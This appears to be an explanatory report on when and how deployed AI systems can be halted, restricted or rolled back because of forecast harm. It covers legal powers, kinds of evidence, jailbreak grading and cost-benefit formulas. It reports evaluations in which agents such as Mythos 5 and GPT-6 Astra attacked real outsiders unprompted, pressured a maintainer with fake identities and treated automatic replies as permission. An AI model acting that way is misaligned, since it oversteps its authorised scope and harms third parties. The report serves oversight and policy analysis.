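# Halting, restricting or rolling back a deployed AI system because of predicted harm

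## What it means to stop a deployed AI system before harm occurs

Companies, regulators and judges sometimes have to decide whether an AI system already in use should keep running, even though the harm they fear has not happened. Suppose a company has been selling access to a new model for three weeks when outside researchers show that a certain wording gets past its filters and makes it plan break-ins into computer networks. Nobody has reported a break-in. The company's engineers say that the trick works only in narrow circumstances and that a better filter will be ready in ten days. They may be right, but nobody outside the company can check. Hospitals and banks have already built the model into their daily work. A manager, an official or a judge has to decide what to do, perhaps by that evening.

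### Halt, restriction, rollback and conditional halt

A deployed system is an AI model or product in use by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that built it. Companies also pause the training of models that nobody uses yet, but that is a different decision because it takes nothing away from users.

A halt takes a deployed system, or one of its functions, out of use for everyone, temporarily or permanently. In 2016 Microsoft halted its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because of its abusive output. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that this halt was easy because no other product yet depended on Tay. A restriction keeps the system running with fewer users, functions, permissions or places of use. For example, when the American road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer function, the cars stayed on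 the road and received a software update that added warnings and limits.

A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. For example, a developer might find that this month's update writes working malware and put last month's version back. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for a shutdown that removes previous versions too. A conditional halt begins when someone breaks a stated condition or ends when someone meets one. In 2013, for example, American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method.

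### Who holds a switch

Most people who use a large model don't have it on their own machine. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, on servers that it owns or rents from a cloud provider. Another firm builds an application, such as an assistant that drafts hospital letters. The application sends each request to the model over the internet and shows the user the answer. In newer products, the application also acts on the answer, for example by sending an e-mail, running code or placing an order. A system that carries out tasks in this way, over many steps and with little human supervision, is called an agent.

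Every party along this chain can turn something off, and none of them can turn off everything. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, maps six places at which a halt can take hold in a running agent, down to the processors and the power supply. The parties nearest the user have these means:

| Party | What it can switch off | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's answers, for everyone or for chosen customers | The application's program, and instructions the model has already issued |
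| Cloud provider | The servers it rents out | The same program, if its owner starts it again elsewhere |
| Application firm | Its own product, and the product's access to mail, files or payments | The model, for every other customer |
| User | Their own use | Everyone else's use |

The model's answer becomes an action only when the program carries it out. Whoever controls the program's passwords can therefore stop it from making payments, whatever the model writes. But no control in the system can recall a sent message or reverse a completed payment. Perez worries more that different parties hold the power and the knowledge needed to halt a system. The authority entitled to order a halt may lack the technical means to carry it out, while the hospital that first notices a fault can end only its own use of the system.

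Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model and run it without permission. The developer can stop hosting its own copy but cannot recall the others. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models. The last good time to stop an open model is therefore before release. Even when a firm has kept its weights private, outsiders cannot easily confirm that it has deleted them. Perez notes that when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered two companies to destroy face-recognition models, it had to rely on the companies' own sworn statements.

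### Two difficulties: the forecast and the developer's word

Someone who wants to stop an AI system before it causes harm has only a forecast to rely on, with no injuries to count as there would be after a car crash. The forecast is that this system, used by these people, will probably cause damage of a certain kind and size within a certain time. Each part of it can be wrong independently. For example, the model may be able to plan a break-in, but nobody with bad intentions may ever ask it to, or attackers may have other tools that work just as well.

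Public authorities have little practice in stopping systems before harm occurs. Perez finds that courts and agencies have mostly ordered stops after an incident. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 before anyone had established the cause of the danger, which was bold by the standards of the field, but two aircraft had already crashed. A lack of incidents also does not establish that the most capable AI systems are safe. Perez discusses an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a system able to work out which misbehaviour its overseers would notice might limit itself to misbehaviour they would miss. A fall in the number of incidents would then not be evidence of safety. The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often this happens.

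The other difficulty is that the developer holds the best evidence and has a stake in the decision. It will usually propose to keep the system running behind safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent harm, such as a filter, an access limit or monitoring. It may also commit to monitoring how people use the system and acting on what it finds. Its claim that these measures work is an assurance until somebody else has tested it. The developer's staff design the tests, interpret the results and largely decide what outsiders may examine, while the company could lose revenue, reputation and perhaps lawsuits if the system goes out of service. O'Brien and colleagues also point to competition, because customers cut off by a careful company can move to a less careful one.

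A developer's assurance can be true even if the developer has an interest in the outcome. Aircraft makers have the same interest, and aviation works with it. Airlines employ engineers who know the aircraft and can challenge its maker, and accident investigators are independent of both. Perez sees no equivalent for AI, because the firms that use a model cannot inspect it and regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate one. Decision-makers who cannot test an assurance can only guess how much to discount it.

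### The company, the government and the court

Perez gives a rough picture of who stops AI systems in practice. He had two language models from rival developers independently classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, then settled their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. The AI system was central in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those nothing stopped it. Of the 241 stops, private bodies, usually the company itself, made 76. Agencies and other executive authorities ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and technical cut-offs inside the systems stopped the other 32. Halts that prevent harm rarely reach such a catalogue, so these counts don't show how often a forecast alone has been enough to stop a system.

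The company that runs a system has the most options and can act soonest. It can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter answers, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest setting some of these measures to trigger automatically where a failure would spread before people could meet to decide on a response. The company also has the logs and test results, but it mostly lacks an obligation to act. Perez read the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published and found commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but no provision for halting a model already running.

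A government can order a company to halt a system if the law gives it the power. Many agencies can issue an order that takes effect at once, which courts can review afterwards. Others need a court's approval first. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must petition a judge. The powers over AI are scattered. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only three of those apply to a system in operation rather than to a service or its sale. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider refuses. In South Korea, the head of any central government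 agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse.

The United States has no such statute for AI, so the Commerce Department used export-control law when it moved against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged that legal basis plausible. In July, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it by early October. Officials in all these places depend heavily on what developers tell them. California, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its law gives the office that receives the reports no power to interrupt the model.

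A court can act only after somebody brings a case. The judge can then forbid a company to offer a function, attach conditions to its continued use, or cancel a stop that a regulator has imposed, as a federal judge did in 2010 with the American moratorium on deepwater drilling. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for a danger expected next week. LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, for example, argued for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could shut out hiQ's automated data collection. Most legal systems have faster routes. A temporary injunction, also called a preliminary injunction, orders a party to do or stop something until the court has decided the case. In summary proceedings, the procedure used for the Dutch order against the chatbot Grok, a judge gives a provisional decision without a full trial or full taking of evidence. The judge works mainly from what the two sides submit,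 and the side asking for the halt has seldom seen the developer's internal tests.

### Wrongful stops and missed stops

A decision about stopping an AI system can halt one that would have done no serious harm (a wrongful stop) or leave one running that does (a missed stop). Perez illustrates both errors with the emergency button beside an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing it needlessly can injure the people on the steps.

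Deciding quickly makes both errors more likely, because the decision-maker has weaker evidence. In an invented example, a regulator receives 100 alarms, 20 of them about systems that would do serious harm. One day of testing correctly classifies 70 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless systems, so a regulator who follows the tests leaves 6 dangerous systems running and halts 24 harmless ones. Two weeks of testing correctly classifies 90 per cent of each, which reduces the errors to 2 dangerous systems left running and 8 harmless ones halted. After one day, the regulator could avoid some of the wrongful stops by demanding stronger proof, but would then miss more of the dangerous systems. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and all 20 dangerous systems stay in use for the two weeks unless someone restricts or halts them provisionally.

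A failure to stop a harmful system is also easier to detect than an unnecessary halt, because it leaves victims. After a halt, nobody can observe what the system would have done, so the company can keep claiming that it was harmless while the regulator claims that the halt prevented a disaster. Officials who expect blame only for visible mistakes will lean towards stopping the system, while company managers, who see the lost revenue at once, will lean towards keeping it running.

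In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases in Perez's incident data, someone could have used an available stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but missing, and he attributes 506 of those gaps to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technology. This split is uncertain because his two coders agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and he classed fabricated images and similar content as a legal gap by convention. In cases involving physical harms or agents, the gap was usually technical.

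### The order of the decision

To make a sound decision, the decision-maker first judges whether the evidence for the predicted harm is strong enough to act on. The decision-maker then compares the harm that stopping would cause with the harm that waiting might cause, and chooses between a restriction, a rollback and a full shutdown. If the developer offers safeguards in return for staying in service, someone has to test them. The last step is to set the terms of restart, which lawmakers have neglected most. Perez found no rule in any of the forty instruments on who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. How closely this sequence is followed in practice depends on who decides. A company can work through it in private with its own data, a government may issue its order first and settle the terms later, and a judge hears only the questions that the parties bring, under rules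 that differ between the Netherlands and the United States.

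## Judging whether a forecast of harm is strong enough to act on

Each part of a forecast can be wrong independently of the others, so evidence that a system can do something dangerous does not show that it will, or that its safeguards and the defences of the people it affects would fail. The decision-maker has to work out which parts the evidence supports and which are still assumptions.

### Five kinds of evidence

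| Evidence, from most to least informative | Assumption needed to reach the forecast |
|---|---|
| Harm already done and likely to recur | The conditions that produced the harm still hold |
| A dangerous act in live use, without damage | Whatever prevented the damage will fail at some point |
| A dangerous act in a test | The system would act the same way in ordinary use, with its safeguards on |
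| A capability shown in a test | Somebody will use it, and real targets are no better defended than the test target |
| Expert opinion | The experts judge well about events that none of them has observed |

Rows lower in the table depend on more assumptions. Someone who relies on expert opinion usually has to make most of the other assumptions.

Once a harm has happened, it is clear that each step leading to it is possible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The remaining question is whether the company has removed the cause. If it has cut off the agent's internet access, the break-in is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do next month.

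Predicting harm from a near miss requires slightly more assumptions. Suppose an agent in ordinary use at a hospital pharmacy orders ten times the correct dose, and one pharmacist's check prevents the harm. If the agent makes this mistake once a day and pharmacists catch 99 per cent of them, a wrong dose will get through about every hundred days.

Capability tests show what a system can do when it is given the task. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a simulated attack on a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved the attack's goal in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical run of GPT-6.2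 Astra cost $168, which most attackers could afford. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, there were no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Real networks could therefore be harder or easier to attack than the test suggests.

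If an AI system does something dangerous in a test without being asked, that is stronger evidence for a forecast of harm than the capability alone, because the forecast no longer depends on a malicious user.

Expert opinion is the weakest of the five, but it often arrives first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI based this on internal test results and expert assessments. The phrase gives no probability, so it could describe a 1 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance. The opinion served mainly as a reason to test further, and OpenAI later concluded that Astra met the critical threshold after the model built a working attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the computer.

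Numerical forecasts need records of similar events. An analyst can divide an attack into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that researchers have done this for criminals who use AI to hack, because decades of records show how break-ins proceed. They find that the method fails for AI systems that their operators can no longer control. Researchers have no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic cases to count and only immature tests of how models are inclined to behave. A precise percentage for that kind of harm therefore deserves suspicion.

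The ranking applies to kinds of evidence, so a strong piece of evidence of a lower-ranked kind can outweigh a weak piece of a higher-ranked kind. For example, a capability test that two independent teams have repeated is a better guide than an old accident whose cause no longer exists.

### Four criteria for grading a jailbreak

The news that forces a quick decision is often about a jailbreak, which combines a capability with a failed safeguard. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* proposed four criteria for grading jailbreaks. The company was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two criteria describe what the attacker gets, and the other two describe how quickly the technique could cause harm.

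In an invented example of a minor finding, a researcher tells the company in confidence that forty rounds of skilled rewording made its model point out a flaw in one old program. Free scanning tools find most flaws of this type but miss this one. In an invented example of a severe finding, somebody posts a sentence on a public forum that makes the model write working break-in tools for dozens of kinds of business software. Professional testers say the model does in an hour what takes them a week.

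| Criterion | Minor finding | Severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Low: one flaw that free scanners miss | Highest: it greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: on how many different tasks does it work? | Zero: a single flaw | High: dozens of kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort turns it into an attack? | Low: it takes skill and many attempts | High: it works on the first try |
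| Discoverability: how easily can somebody obtain it? | Zero: a trusted researcher has kept it secret | Highest: it is already public |

In a fuller draft that followed Fable 5's return to service, Anthropic turned the criteria into a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The assessor scores each criterion, and the total determines the level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The minor finding would rank near the bottom and the severe one at the top. If free scanners had also found the flaw in the old program, the capability gain would have been zero, and scoring would have stopped at level 0 however easy the technique was to use.

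Assessors still have to use their judgment. Two competent testers may disagree about whether an output speeds up an expert significantly or merely helps a beginner. Assessors also have to guess who knows the technique. A devastating jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, which lowers the total, even though a criminal group may have found it independently. Anthropic's draft therefore lets the assessor raise the level, for example when a single output is dangerous enough by itself or when no fix is likely soon, but never lower it. This rule favours caution, but it works only if the assessor wants to be cautious, and the assessor will usually be the developer.

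Anthropic's June proposal also sets no severity level at which the company would take a model out of service. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately. The scheme also covers only people who misuse a model. OpenAI lists two routes to severe damage from a model as capable as Astra, malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model itself, and a jailbreak score does not measure the second.

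### What the system adds to other available tools

Measuring capability gain is one form of a test that applies to misuse generally. The tester tries to get the exact output people fear with tools an attacker already has, such as search engines, scanners, older models and models anyone can download. The tester then measures the difference in success, time, skill and cost between using these tools and using the deployed system. Only this difference counts towards the forecast, because the rest of the danger would remain after a halt.

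Whether a forecast of harm justifies action can change even if the system stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to this flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic made a similar argument in the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, reporting that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in question.

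Critics can object that the test lets every developer justify keeping its model in use by pointing to the others. Suppose five companies sell models that give a burglar the same help with electronic locks. Each company truthfully says that halting its own model would change nothing, so all five stay in use, even though halting them all would take the help away.

The right comparison depends on what the decision-maker controls. A regulator with power over all five companies should treat the five models as one source of harm and compare them with what would remain after it had acted on all of them. That remainder consists of published information and openly released models, which nobody can recall. A single company, or a judge with one company in court, can't make the others stop. They can correctly predict what a halt would achieve by comparing that company's model with the alternatives, including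 the other four models, though they may still have other reasons to order a halt. The tester must also use the rival model as an attacker would find it, because a model that refuses the request until somebody breaks its safeguards isn't an equally available tool.

Openly released models limit how long restricting a closed model can make a difference. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the feared harm depends on hacking ability that only the newest closed model has, the forecast may therefore hold for about half a year. After that, an attacker could probably get similar help from an open model, which no company can switch off.

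Comparing a model with other tools people could use is of little use when the model acts on its own initiative. If an agent breaks into a company's network while doing an unrelated job, it doesn't matter that a criminal could have done the same with other software. No criminal had chosen that target, and the break-in would not have happened if the agent had been out of service.

### Two tests in which models attacked outsiders

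In July 2026 AISI set seven models a hacking challenge inside simulated networks. The testers left the internet open so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' safety classifiers to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, the agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, accounted for 17 of these acts, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 2, in one of its 35 runs.

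In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Sol's acts were less serious. In one, the model made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, but OpenAI says the set-up did not work.

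These runs show that a model can direct harmful acts at real outsiders without being told to. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet tell. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the ten runs are not independent. The software developer Simon Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the rate to a customer whose classifiers are on. They are less reassuring about agents in general, since many have internet access and difficult tasks.

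Anthropic searched for similar behaviour on a much larger scale by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about from its own tests, and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that such serious acts are rare, although Anthropic ran the search itself and used its own model to read the transcripts.

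AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each of which the testers ran five times. A supply-chain attack places malicious code in software that other people install. In each scenario the model faced a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be open by accident. In fact, other AI models produced all the responses, and nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. The testers again switched off the classifiers. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but the testers ran it on fewer scenarios.

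The 29.2 per cent rate comes from nearly impossible hacking challenges, which few customers give a model, so it does not estimate the share of live tasks in which Astra would attack somebody. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Souly and colleagues added one line to the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The rate may be too low even for the test itself, because some runs used up their budget before the model had finished.

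The gap between Astra and Sol is also hard to generalize to live use. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites one simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. These results and the gap can both be correct, because a model may break rules less often in everyday work but more often when it has no permitted way to finish a hard task. A decision-maker therefore has to know which situation is closer to the actual use. OpenAI warns in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

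In one respect, the September test does resemble live use at a company that lets agents work overnight with automatic replies. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It treated this reply as approval in 44 per cent of runs.

The main doubt about the simulation is that a model may recognise it. The model might then attack targets it considers fictional but leave real people alone, or it might behave well because it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the first possibility. During the July attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. The researchers took the summary from which the model continues a long task and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer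 was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample they observed when they let it carry on with the task. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added a section telling it not to.

The belief that nobody was real is therefore a poor explanation for Mythos 5's actions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such acts as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. But they left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results, so that belief may still explain Astra's 29.2 per cent.

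Together, the two evaluations support a fairly strong forecast of harm from agents that work on hard hacking tasks with open internet access and no classifiers, but only a weak one for a question-answering assistant without tools.

### When a trial does not find the feared harm

Many people have feared that AI models would help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either the help of AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

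This result doesn't prove that the models are safe, though a developer could present it that way because the AI group did slightly worse. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI help, compared with 5 of 76 without it. With so few successes, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these counts is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. It runs from AI help cutting the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to AI help nearly tripling it.

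If AI help doubled a beginner's chance of success from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten. The researchers would have needed roughly 900 participants to reliably rule out a doubling at such low success rates. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore evidence of safety only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. The decision-maker should settle how large that is before seeing the result.

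The trial counts against the more dramatic forecasts. If AI help had enabled most beginners to finish the work, far more than 4 of 77 would have done so. The data make it unlikely that AI help raised the completion rate by more than about 6 percentage points. How reassuring this is depends on how many people might try. It also depends on how far a result for mid-2025 models applies to their much more capable successors, which the trial cannot show.

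Alarming results from small samples are uncertain too. One run out of 35 is about 3 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate under July's conditions could be well below 1 per cent or as high as 15 per cent.

### Questions to answer within an hour

A decision-maker who has only an hour cannot commission a trial but can find out what the forecast claims. One example is the model from the start of this report, which plans break-ins into computer networks when a certain wording gets past its filter.

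The decision-maker should ask who could cause the harm. Here it might be any customer who has learned the wording, or only the researchers who reported it. If the worry is that the model will act by itself, the relevant people are the customers who let it run as an agent. The company can count them from its records.

The forecast also has to make clear how the harm would occur. Writing down each step from the request to the damage usually reveals which one has the least support. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting a usable plan, and the plan then has a 30 per cent chance of defeating the target's defences. One attempt then has a 6 per cent chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 95 per cent. The number of people likely to try can therefore matter more than each attempt's chance of success. If every attempt depends on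 the same uncertain weakness, the attempts are not independent and the 95 per cent figure is too high.

How soon the harm could occur depends largely on who has the technique and how much work it still needs. A prompt that is already on a public forum and works the first time could lead to an attack within hours. If only one researcher has the technique and each use takes days of skilled work, the company may have time to test its new filter before deciding. A forecast without a date doesn't help the company choose between acting tonight and acting next week.

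Finally, the decision-maker should write down, before looking, what observation would show the forecast to be wrong. In this case an independent tester might get an equally good plan from an old, freely downloadable model that afternoon, or a security professional might try the plan on a test network and find that it fails. Either result would weaken the case for a halt considerably. A week without reported break-ins would weaken it much less, because victims often take longer than that to notice an intruder, so there would probably be no reports yet even if the forecast were right. If those who want the halt cannot name any observation that would change their minds, they have not yet made a forecast that anyone can check. The same goes for a developer that cannot name any result that would persuade it to stop. A court can ask these questions as quickly as a company can, but how much of this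 a judge would require depends on the legal standard of proof.

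## Comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of waiting

Halting an AI system also does damage, so even a well-supported forecast of harm does not settle whether to halt it. Hospitals lose a tool, the developer loses sales, and people who were using the system safely have to stop. The decision-maker has to weigh this damage against the predicted harm before anyone knows whether the forecast will come true.

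### The rule from American injunction law

American judges face a similar problem when somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, because they too risk either a wrongful stop or a missed stop. The law professor John Leubsdorf analysed the problem in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) in terms of the harm that each mistake could cause. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this kind of analysis into a formula. Posner, a federal appeals judge, was reviewing an order that stopped a maker of surgical staplers from dropping its distributor. He wrote that a judge should grant such an order if, and only if,

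P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- P is the probability that the plaintiff, who wants the order, will win at trial. The defendant's chance of winning is therefore 1 − P.
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order.
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Harm is irreparable if a payment after the trial would not make up for it. The distributor held between $10m and $30m of unsold staplers, and the maker was insolvent, so the distributor could not count on collecting damages later. The maker was better protected, because the distributor had posted a $5m bond to cover losses from a mistaken order. The judge also adds harm to third parties to whichever side it belongs on.

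Applied to an AI system, the rule is to halt it if the expected harm prevented exceeds the cost of the halt, or p × L × e > C. The chance that the system would otherwise cause the feared harm during the period of the halt is p, L is the size of the loss, e is the share of the expected loss that a halt would prevent, and C is the cost of the halt to everyone affected.

This differs from Posner's formula in two ways. His P is the chance that the plaintiff is legally in the right, whereas p is the chance that the predicted harm occurs. He also multiplies the defendant's harm by 1 − P, because he counts that harm only if the injunction was a mistake. Here C counts in full, because a hospital that loses its AI assistant for two weeks bears the cost whether or not the forecast was right. When p is only a few per cent, this second difference hardly affects the result.

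Posner said that he was not offering a new legal standard and that judges usually cannot quantify the factors. The law article *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* reports that trial judges who tried to use the formula were often unsure how. American courts have further requirements for stopping harm that has not happened yet. The formula is still useful to a company or a regulator because it shows which numbers matter and how wrong an estimate can be before the answer changes.

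### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company is considering taking a model out of service for 14 days while it repairs a filter. The halt would cost the company and its customers $20m. If the model stays in service, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will cause a wave of break-ins costing $2bn during those 14 days. A halt would prevent only 80 per cent of the expected loss, because some attackers already have what they need.

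The expected loss is 2 per cent of $2bn, or $40m. The halt prevents $32m of it and costs $20m, for an expected net gain of $12m. The halt would break even if the chance of harm were 1.25 per cent, or 1 in 80. The company therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 80, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If the chance is 2 per cent, the halt has to prevent at least half of the expected loss to be worth its cost.

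Now suppose that the developer's engineers offer a new filter that they can switch on today, so that the model can stay in use. They say that it removes 90 per cent of the risk, but nobody has tested it. Let q be the chance that it works as claimed, and assume that otherwise it does nothing. If the model runs with this filter, a halt has less left to prevent, and it pays only while

32 × (1 − 0.9q) > 20

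that is, while q is below about 42 per cent. A decision-maker who thinks the filter more likely than not to work should keep the model running, even with serious doubts about the engineers' claim.

The engineers would need a much stronger case for the filter if the possible loss were larger. If the feared loss were $10bn instead of $2bn, the halt would be worth its cost unless the filter was at least 97 per cent likely to work. Above $12.5bn, the halt would be worth its cost even if the filter were certain to work as claimed, because the expected loss from the remaining tenth of the risk would exceed the cost of the halt.

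### Testing before deciding

The decision-maker can also have the filter tested. Suppose the test takes two days, costs almost nothing and shows for certain whether the filter works. The decision-maker currently puts q at 30 per cent, and both the risk and the cost of the halt are spread evenly over the 14 days. The table compares each option with running the model with the untested filter for all 14 days.

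| Option | Expected gain, first 2 days | Expected gain, other 12 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for all 14 days | $0.48m | $2.88m | $3.36m |
| Test while the model runs, then decide | $0 | $7.20m | $7.20m |
| Halt during the test, then decide | $0.48m | $7.20m | $7.68m |

If the test shows that the filter doesn't work, halting for the remaining 12 days gains about $10.3m. This result has a 70 per cent chance, so the expected gain is $7.2m. There is a 30 per cent chance that the filter works, in which case the model stays in service or returns to it. If the model were instead halted for the full 14 days regardless of the test result, the last 12 days would cost $17.1m in that case and prevent only $2.7m of expected loss.

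Halting during the test is slightly better than testing while the model runs because q is still below 42 per cent. Until the result arrives, each day out of service prevents a little more expected harm than it costs. The advantage is only $0.48m, so modest changes to the numbers reverse the order of these two options:

- If the decision-maker thinks the filter more than 42 per cent likely to work, the model should run during the test.
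- The model should also keep running if any halt, however short, has a fixed cost above $1.6m, for example because customers have to rewrite their software to do without the model. Testing first avoids this cost whenever the filter turns out to work.

The short halt can be much more valuable when the risk is concentrated at the start. If attackers already have the technique and half of the risk falls in the first two days, halting for those two days gains $8.8m. After that, the risk is low enough that another 12 days out of service would cost slightly more than the harm they prevent, even if the filter has failed its test.

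The test also has to be quick and fairly accurate. If the model runs during testing, a test that takes more than about eight days is worse than halting for the full 14, because too much of the risky period has passed by the time the result arrives. If the model is out of service during a two-day test that is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected gain falls from $7.68m to about $6.5m, which is still almost double the gain from the full halt. If the test is right less than 62.5 per cent of the time, the decision-maker should halt for the full period whatever the result. Whether testers can reach such accuracy in two days depends on how they test safeguards.

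### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation used a 2 per cent chance of harm. If experts can only place the chance between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected loss prevented by a 14-day halt, before any new filter, ranges from $1.6m to $80m. The halt's $20m cost falls within that range, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

One response is to average the two estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. If 0.1 and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average is 2.55 per cent and the halt prevents an expected $40.8m of harm. Someone who gives the low figure an 80 per cent chance of being right gets an average of 1.08 per cent, and the expected harm prevented falls to $17.3m. Both calculations are correct, but there may be no evidence to settle which weights to use.

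Economists and lawyers have proposed other ways to decide. Some give extra weight to irreversible losses, and others put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

### Irreversible losses

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave an economic argument for waiting before doing something irreversible. Suppose a dam would earn $10m but flood a valley. There is a 30 per cent chance that the valley will prove to be worth $30m, perhaps because of a rare plant, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Building now has an expected gain of $1m. If a year's survey would reveal the valley's value and the delay costs $1m, waiting has an expected gain of $6m, because the builders would go ahead only if the valley was worthless.

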